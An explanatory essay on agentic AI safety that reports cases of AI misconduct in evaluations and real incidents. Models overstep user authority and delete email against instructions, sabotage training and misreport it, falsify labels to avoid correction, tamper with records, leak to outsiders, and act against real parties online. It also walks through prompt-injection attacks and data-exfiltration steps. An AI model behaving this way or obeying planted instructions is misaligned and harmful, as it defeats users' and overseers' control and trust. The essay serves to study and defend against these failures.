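Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is encouraging, but the scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

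### Why some chat training carries over

The experiments seem to conflict. Models' refusals in chat poorly predicted what they did with tools, yet training on a small set of chats nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests of agents.

Part of the answer is that the experiments tested different things. Gupta and colleagues gave models harmful requests, while the blackmail test gave models a harmless job and an opportunity to do wrong. Nobody has reported how a model trained on Anthropic's advice examples performs on Gupta and colleagues' prompts.

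The content of the training probably matters too. A set of refusals may teach a model little more than which requests to answer with a refusal. An explanation of why it is wrong to exploit someone's secret applies equally to giving advice and to sending an email. This is roughly Anthropic's hypothesis, and the 19% result supports it, because those conversations had the same format and subject but worse answers. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

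Training a model to refuse in plain text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied models with a tool for opening web pages. Before any extra training, seven models opened the page for between 8% and 90% of harmful requests, and about a third of those calls came with a written refusal. They then trained models to refuse such requests in plain text. In the three cases where a model kept using the tool normally for harmless requests, it made fewer harmful calls, though it still made some. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

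Safe actions don't guarantee safe answers either. Mistral 7B opened the page for only 8% of the harmful requests. When it left the page closed, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. To know how an agent behaves, a developer therefore has to test both its replies and its tool calls.

### Teaching an agent to check first

Developers can also include tools in the safety training. In MOSAIC, the Microsoft method that Agarwal and colleagues tested on small models, an agent writes a plan, can write a safety check, and then acts or refuses. It refuses by calling a tool that has a field for the reason and ends the run.

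The check is optional, and the model learns when to use it. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a check on 72% of its turns in a test with harmful tasks, Phi-4 on 30.5%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 0.1%. Qwen3 also became much better at finishing harmless tasks, but the checks can hardly explain that improvement because it almost never wrote them.

The clearest evidence for the check comes from versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with and without it. The version with the check refused 87% of harmful tasks and had a harm score of 0.09, compared with 59% and 0.12 for the version without it. Comparing whole runs during training also helped, as a version trained on separate scores for each run had a harm score of 0.14.

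The same structure also lowered the harm score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 0.31 to 0.07. However, the model then refused 19% of harmless tasks, up from none.

### Failures that remained in 2026

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models for remaining problems in fictional workplaces, where another AI played the people around them. They ran each model 20 times for the workplace scenarios. Because they had searched for situations that made particular models fail, the results show that a problem recurs but can't be used to rank the models fairly.

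In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. It objected to an experiment that would stop another model from reporting on its own inner states, and its managers overruled it. It then replaced a file with zeros, so that the training ran without the intended effect, and reported success. It admitted this only when a manager asked detailed questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did. In 12 of its runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model.

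In another scenario, a company founder had paid himself $35,000 before closing the business. GPT-5.5 helped him send investors a misleading figure, then removed the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked. It refused only when he wanted to change the board minutes. Each model was run 20 times. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop without his permission.

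The researchers also asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said the opposite label would do this, the error rate was 3.3%. The task needed only one reply and no tools, but if training software uses the label without anyone reading it, a false label can do as much damage as a false entry in a database.

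The last case involved Claude Opus 4.5 at a fictional version of Anthropic that had exaggerated a new model's resistance to jailbreaks. Opus 4.5 raised the problem with management, which dismissed it. After the system blocked its emails to outside auditors, Opus 4.5 gave a nervous junior employee the evidence and helped her word a post for researchers at other companies. When the researchers tested more models, direct leaks were rare, and Opus 4.7 had the most, with 3 in 20 runs.

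A safety check like MOSAIC's might help in the fraud case, where GPT-5.5 had the relevant facts but often failed to act on them. It would probably help less with the sabotage, the false labels and the leak, where the models had already thought about right and wrong, and their conclusions led them to deceive people or go behind their backs. Training a model to reason about ethics could make such behavior more likely unless it also teaches the model to object openly and accept being overruled. Anthropic's most effective instruction in the blackmail repairs included leaving the final decision to humans, but the experiments didn't test how much that part contributed.

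## An assistant that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway and kept going as she messaged it to stop. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job was to keep AI systems doing what people want. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

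The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Yue ran on a Mac mini and controlled from her phone through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent was searching the inbox up to 20 messages at a time, and it labelled one command "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. Yue asked what it was doing at 6.00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, told it to stop at 6.02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that none of this worked, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later admitted to trashing and archiving hundreds of emails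 against her instruction.

### How the instruction disappeared

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens a history that has grown too long for the context window. Her inbox was so large that it triggered this step. From then on, the model worked from a shortened history that included the task of clearing the inbox but not her instruction to wait for approval.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. A test inbox of 50 emails takes 25,000 tokens, which fits easily. A real inbox of 5,000 emails takes 2.5 million, enough to fill the window about twelve times. If each compaction keeps the instruction with probability q, the chance that it survives n compactions is

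qⁿ

With q = 0.95 and n = 12, that is about 54%.

The same formula explains why Yue's earlier success was misleading. In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that weeks of trying the agent on a small "toy" inbox had made her overconfident. If the toy inbox never triggered compaction, then n was 0 and the instruction was certain to survive, however small q was, so she could not have learned anything about q by running the same test for longer.

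This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete, because agents also break rules that are still in their context. A harness could store the user's rules separately and add them to every query, which would keep them in context but wouldn't force the model to follow them.

### Why her messages didn't stop it

According to OpenClaw's *chat commands and stopping*, a message that arrives while the agent is working joins the run by default at the next "model boundary", when the harness next queries the model. Until then, any command already running continues. If that command is a loop that trashes emails in batches, the model may not receive "stop" until the loop has finished.

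Two other settings hold new messages until the whole run ends. Only a fourth, "interrupt", aborts the run, and OpenClaw's *Messages and delivery* labels it a legacy option. The documentation covers a later version of the software, so Yue's settings may have been different.

Even a message that arrives in time only adds text to the model's input. It makes the model more likely to stop, but the harness will still execute the next tool call if the model produces one. Yue could only send text from her phone. Killing the processes worked because it shut down the harness.

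### Actions that can't be undone

Yue could have ignored a bad list of suggestions. An agent's mistake does more harm, and how much more depends largely on whether someone can undo it.

Yue's agent moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them. She couldn't have done so if the agent had deleted them permanently. Sending an email is worse in one respect, because the sender can't make the recipient forget it.

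The same command can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Programmers use a tool called Git to save versions of their work, and one Git command resets a project to the last saved version. This destroys any unsaved changes but is harmless if there are none. Anthropic therefore gives the automated check in Claude Code a report on unsaved changes before such a command runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits to files inside the project skip the check because users can review them through version control.

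People who approve an agent's actions also need to know which ones they can reverse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. They recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions a user could reverse. An email assistant could make its actions easier to reverse by moving messages to the trash instead of deleting them, and by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes.

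### Authority granted and authority exercised

Yue's agent had access to the whole inbox, including the power to delete. She had granted it much less, namely to read the emails and make suggestions. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, write A for the authority the user granted and auth(a) for the authority that an action a exercises. The agent exceeds its authority when

auth(a) ⊄ A

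that is, when the action uses any power that the user didn't grant. Nothing in this condition mentions damage.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, opens with a nearly identical story that ends better. Emily, an invented user, asks her agent which work emails she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. She checks and finds only unimportant threads and promotions, so she has lost nothing. The agent still did something she hadn't allowed, and a test that measured only damage would have marked the run as safe.

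Although a good human assistant also does small things without asking, Emily had to check the deletions to learn that they were harmless. If she can't rely on the agent to stop at suggestions, she has to check after every request, which removes much of the benefit of having an assistant.

### Overstepping in one run out of five

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents do this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each case, they wrote a "contract" that specified the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's authority. In one case, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

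The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks in ten areas, such as travel, finance and healthcare. Each task includes pressure to overstep, for example a vague instruction or an allowed route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. One of the 14 kinds of pressure, close to Yue's situation, is a large collection of material that crowds out an early detail about what the agent may do. The test environment never blocked the forbidden action and always left an allowed way to finish. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning.

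Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each run included a forbidden action, and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs.

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked the user before finishing |
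|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues' data don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, because they built the tasks from known failures and deliberately added pressure. The rate for everyday requests could be much lower. It could also be higher on long jobs, since these runs lasted about five minutes at most. The judge may also have missed some violations, because it checked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract.

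Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped, although it seemed to make GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more. Finishing the task was not a sign of good behaviour, since agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed. They also overstepped about as often when it would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

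The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, about 47% of these sets of three would include at least one overstep, but only 24% did. Overstepping therefore tended to recur in particular combinations of agent and task. Developers can find such cases by testing, but a user who tries again may well get the same result.

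The agent overstepped less often in runs where it asked the user something before finishing, 14.0% against 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agent may both ask more and overstep less in runs where it is more careful. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

Agents can usually finish a task without exceeding their permissions. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting unauthorised shortcut and an allowed route. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking a limit.

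All of this happened in simulated environments, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents exceeding their authority on the live internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set the agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and given them internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by one Anthropic model, Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but the project's human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

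The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards, and a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible in some runs. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. Internet access gave the agents far more power than the task required, and the only limit on how they used it was an unstated expectation.

### Limits outside the model

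Li and Zhao argue that developers can't solve this problem by training models to refuse. When a chatbot writes something harmful, such as a defamatory article, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. But the harm in an action depends on whether the user allowed what it does, and the command alone doesn't show that. The command to delete user 7731 looks the same whether the account's owner asked for it or nobody did.

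Li and Zhao conclude that refusal is the wrong safeguard because it can only block an action entirely. Usually the safe response is to do the task with less power, for instance by using a tool that opens one folder instead of the whole account. Counting refusals doesn't show whether the agent limited its access this way, since it completes the task either way. They propose separate scores for whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it ignored instructions planted by outsiders.

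They would enforce the limit through least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives a program only the powers its task requires. Software outside the model compares each proposed action with what the user has permitted, then allows it, narrows it or refers it to a person. This would have been simple in Yue's case, because the agent only had to read her email and make suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough. Even if the agent had then lost all her instructions, it could not have deleted any messages.

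Part of their evidence comes from ordinary use. They cite a study in which models used no more power than they needed, from start to finish, on under 15% of requests. One reason was convenience, since a tool restricted to one folder requires the model to specify the folder, while a tool for the whole account may require no details.

Their theoretical claim, however, goes too far. They write that the text the model receives doesn't include the authority it was granted, so training can't produce safe actions. But Yue's limit was in the text until compaction removed it, and the users in Zhang and colleagues' tasks stated their requests in words. In about three-quarters of those runs, the agent finished the job without overstepping. The rate of overstepping varied between models, from 15% to 24%, which suggests that training makes a difference. So do Anthropic's experiments, in which retraining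 on examples of ethical advice nearly eliminated blackmail. The argument still supports the more modest claim that training can make overstepping rarer but can't guarantee that an agent will keep to a limit.

### What permissions miss

Permissions have gaps too, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Li and Zhao themselves call specifying authority for open-ended tasks an unsolved problem. Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff includes examples. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program), and it tried to delete copies on the shared server when the user might have meant only those on their own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The permissions were reasonable, since both users may well have needed an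 agent that could delete or cancel things, but the mistake was in choosing which branches to delete and which job to cancel.

Even people sometimes disagree about what an instruction covers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The AI agent also sends the venues, the cities and the type of ticket. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, while the AI judge thought it was normal context, and no list of permissions would have settled the disagreement.

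Translating a user's wishes into permissions also introduces errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that uses a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending money or deleting things, so a user can forbid a whole category. In a simulated test with 120 tools, the software failed to block 14% of the tools a ban should have covered, and blocked 4% that it should have let through.

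An alternative is to have a separate trained model check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a call it should block. The second model blocks any call it judges the user hasn't authorised. One agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to grant full administrative control of the account, but the check blocked it.

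In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had exceeded what users wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. The agent had made the same mistake, so adding a second model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

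Least-privilege permissions work best for limits that are easy to state, such as a ban on deleting when the task only needs suggestions. The agent still needs trained judgement for requests like "clean up old branches", where it must be able to delete but the user hasn't said exactly what to delete.

### When people approve almost everything

Many products leave the difficult cases to the user. Yan tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the task. One group approved or rejected each action. Another first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

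| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
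| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Writing rules first didn't help, and 60% of such actions went through in the group that did so. Those participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they usually said yes when asked.

Some of these approvals were presumably sensible. Almost everybody agreed to let the assistant call the airport, and once a user agrees to an action, the assistant has the authority to take it. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. But a third of the first group let the assistant permanently delete a work record that nobody had asked it to touch.

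Fatigue probably doesn't explain these results, since 18 questions in about 11 minutes is not many. A third group, which had a model approve the routine actions, faced only ten questions and did no better. Programmers can face far more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers rejected fewer of the dangerous ones as their sessions went on.

Asking users more questions can make them pay less attention, because nearly every answer is yes. Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. The user then spends about 83 minutes reading prompts for each dangerous one. Someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time and finishes much sooner. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research which found that people accept consent boxes out of habit when they resemble boxes they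 have seen many times.

Asking users to approve fewer commands could therefore stop more of the dangerous ones. If a product asked only about its riskiest commands, and users stayed as alert as Anthropic's testers were early on, they would reject 17% of the dangerous commands they saw. Even if half of the dangerous commands never reached them, they would stop 8.5% of the total, compared with the roughly 5% that the testers rejected late in their sessions. This assumes that the number of prompts, rather than the length of the session, caused the decline. Both figures are too low for approval alone to be an adequate safeguard against an action that can't be undone.

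Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

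People do object when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of those rejections are probably about the plans' quality rather than their safety, but they show that users are reading them.

Many users turn off permission checks altogether. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked.

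Users who let an agent run can still interrupt it, and Anthropic found that experienced users do so more often than beginners. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. So people are paying some attention, but they may not notice a dangerous command in time, because an agent can send an email in a second.

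## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent can go wrong by losing an instruction, as Summer Yue's did, or by following one that a stranger has planted in an email, web page or file it reads. Security researchers call the second problem prompt injection. The agent comes across the stranger's harmful request while doing a harmless task for the user.

### From a planted email to a leak

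Superhuman is an email app with an AI assistant that can summarise a user's inbox. In a case that became public in January 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that one email could make the assistant leak the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing text meant for the assistant.
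2. The user asks the assistant to summarise recent mail. The software puts this request into the model's input along with the emails, including the attacker's.
3. The model follows the planted text. Its answer includes a link to an image, and the link's address contains material from the user's other emails.
4. The app tries to display the image, so it requests that address. The address belongs to the attacker's Google Form, which stores whatever the request contains.

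*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) traces the leak to the last step, where Superhuman restricted the websites from which its app could load images but allowed docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor reported the flaw, and Superhuman quickly fixed it.

The app sent data to a stranger just by displaying the answer, so the attack didn't require an assistant that could send email. Judging a system only by whether it has write access would miss this risk, because one that only reads and summarises would look fairly safe.

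An attack on an agent that browses the web doesn't need the image trick. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that looks things up and writes reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, a single email could make it pass on private data from the inbox. The instructions in the email could be in tiny or white letters that the user would never notice. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network couldn't detect the leak.

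Both attacks relied on private data, text from an outsider, and a way to send information out, a combination Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but an email assistant needs the first two to be useful. An agent that can delete files can do damage after reading an outsider's instructions, even if it has no private data and no way to send information out.

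### One stream of text

The harness gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and the emails as one long sequence of tokens. A developer can add a label marking the next part as an untrusted email, but the label is also just text. The model may have learned to take the label into account, but nothing forces it to.

Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on why the obvious defenses against hidden instructions fail. Attackers can copy the marks that developers put around untrusted text, and if some instructions have priority over others, attackers can claim that priority for their own. If developers add a second model to check the first, attackers can target that model too.

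Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website might insert a visitor's name into a database command, and a visitor could type part of a command instead of a name. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never executes the name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison is misleading because language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

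A strict boundary would also be inconvenient. A user who says "answer the questions in this email" wants the email to influence what the agent does. The agent should answer a customer's question but not give the same customer somebody else's address. Telling these requests apart depends on knowing what the user would want, and the sender of the email can lie about that.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect version, in which the attacker never talks to the model but plants instructions where the model will read them. In one demonstration, a web page made Bing's chatbot try to get personal details out of its user, who could still refuse to answer. An attack on a chatbot usually produces a bad answer, such as a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site, and the attacker then has to persuade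 a person to act on it, whereas an agent with the right tools can complete the theft itself.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo to test how agents handle instructions planted in the data they read. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making a bank payment, and 629 security tests that combine such tasks with planted instructions. It measures both how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often the attack works, because an agent that ignored every email would avoid attacks sent by email but fail at tasks that require reading it.

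Planted text can also outlast the run in which the agent first read it. Schneier and Raghavan note that a summary of a contaminated conversation may include the injection, while clearing the history loses everything else the agent needs. In Yue's case, compaction apparently removed a genuine instruction, and it could also preserve a false one. The false instruction can even come from the model itself. Willison describes a report in which OpenAI caught some models, during training, writing text into their own compaction summaries that subverted their later behaviour.

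### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate can mean the share of single attempts that work, or the chance that an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. The second number is usually much higher, for the same reason that rare accidents become likely over thousands of actions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3% of these attempts succeeded. Per-attempt success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

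Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, one would almost certainly have worked within the first 25, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

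Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives both kinds of figure. These results are without the company's special filters for planted text:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Single attempts that worked | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | Broke 2 of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |
| Attacks reused from public competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts |
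| Web browsing | 2.6% | Broke 10 of 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each |
| Programming, older automated attacker | 9.3% | Broke 31 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |
| Programming, stronger automated attacker | 57% | Broke 38 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |

The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.07% or 57%, depending on the task and the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but a test with old attacks understates the risk, since a real attacker can invent new ones.

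Another of Anthropic's safeguards caused most of the failures in the programming tests. When a filter for dangerous hacking requests is triggered, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on the older model, which must have failed nearly nine times out of ten. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this is less reassuring because the filter had probably already sent the requests with the most aggressive planted text to the older model.

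Comparisons between companies are also difficult. On the reused attacks, Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker may favour the rivals instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test with the same tool, warns that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well against other models.

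Defenses against prompt injection haven't improved steadily, either. Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against these attacks, and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline without drawing attention to it. They found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

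Criminals are starting to try these attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools for targeting agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Email suits these attacks because it is cheap to send. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million messages read by agents would produce about a thousand successful attacks.

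### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that don't come from its user. This adds no delay and probably explains much of the difference between models. The stronger attacker fooled Claude Sonnet 5 on 19% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 91%, even though Opus 5 ranks higher in Anthropic's range, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. The training may also make a model ignore instructions it should follow, such as the installation steps in a program's documentation, and a test that counts only successful attacks won't detect this.

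Filters are separate programs that look for planted text before the model acts on it. Anthropic measured their effect on the same programming tests:

| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that worked without filter | Attempts that worked with filter | Scenarios broken without filter | Scenarios broken with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 34% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
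| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 18% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The filter stopped most single attempts for three of the four models, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in nearly every scenario. Filters are more useful where repeated attempts are difficult or likely to attract attention.

Published results for new defences also tend to be too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of them published with attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

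Auto mode adds a second check, on the agent's actions. In the browsing test, the two checks together stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the attempts were independent. The main drawback is that auto mode also blocks some ordinary actions, 0.4% of them in Anthropic's earlier test. At that rate, if planted text caused one action in 100,000, there would be about 400 false alarms for every real attack.

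A third approach limits what planted text can do even when it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to an accountant whose address is in her last email. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract an address, attach the invoice and send it. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but has no tools.

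Text planted in the email could make the second model return the attacker's address, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the program was complete before either model read the email. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from, so a rule can require the user's approval before the invoice goes to an address found in an email.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The gap is modest, but it would probably be wider for more open-ended work. A request like "do whatever my manager's email asks" can't become a fixed program before anyone has read the email. Browsing has the same problem, because each page determines the next click. CaMeL therefore gives up some of an agent's ability to adapt. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if a rule requires approval too often, users will approve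 everything.

### Whether the problem can be solved

The NCSC's David C warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that organisations should concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency wants developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The advice amounts to assuming that the trick will sometimes work and applying least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, to limit what it can do if fooled.

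OpenAI said in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Schneier wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025).

Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic about progress. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Less than two months later, the company's system card showed the stronger attacker succeeding against Opus 5 on 91% of attempts without filters. Cherny was describing the evaluations available in July, on which Opus 5 had done well. The later result is good reason to treat any such claim as provisional until someone has built a better attacker.

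These views conflict less than they seem to, because a low failure rate is not a guarantee. A programmer who keeps commands and data separate can show that a database query is safe whatever a visitor types. Training and filters can only make successful attacks on a model rarer. CaMeL comes closer to the guarantee available for databases, but it covers only which actions untrusted text can cause, so the second model can still return a false summary.

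Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude's browser extension and an agent's stored memory. Agents are still vulnerable to outside attackers, so for now the acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can do. If an assistant can only draft replies and has no other way to send data out, its user can catch a strange draft before sending it, but an assistant that pays invoices may have sent the money before anyone looks.

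## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a hard security test, without internet access. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and no outsider had planted instructions for the agents. OpenAI traced the activity to its agents on 20 July, more than two months after they started leaving one another messages.

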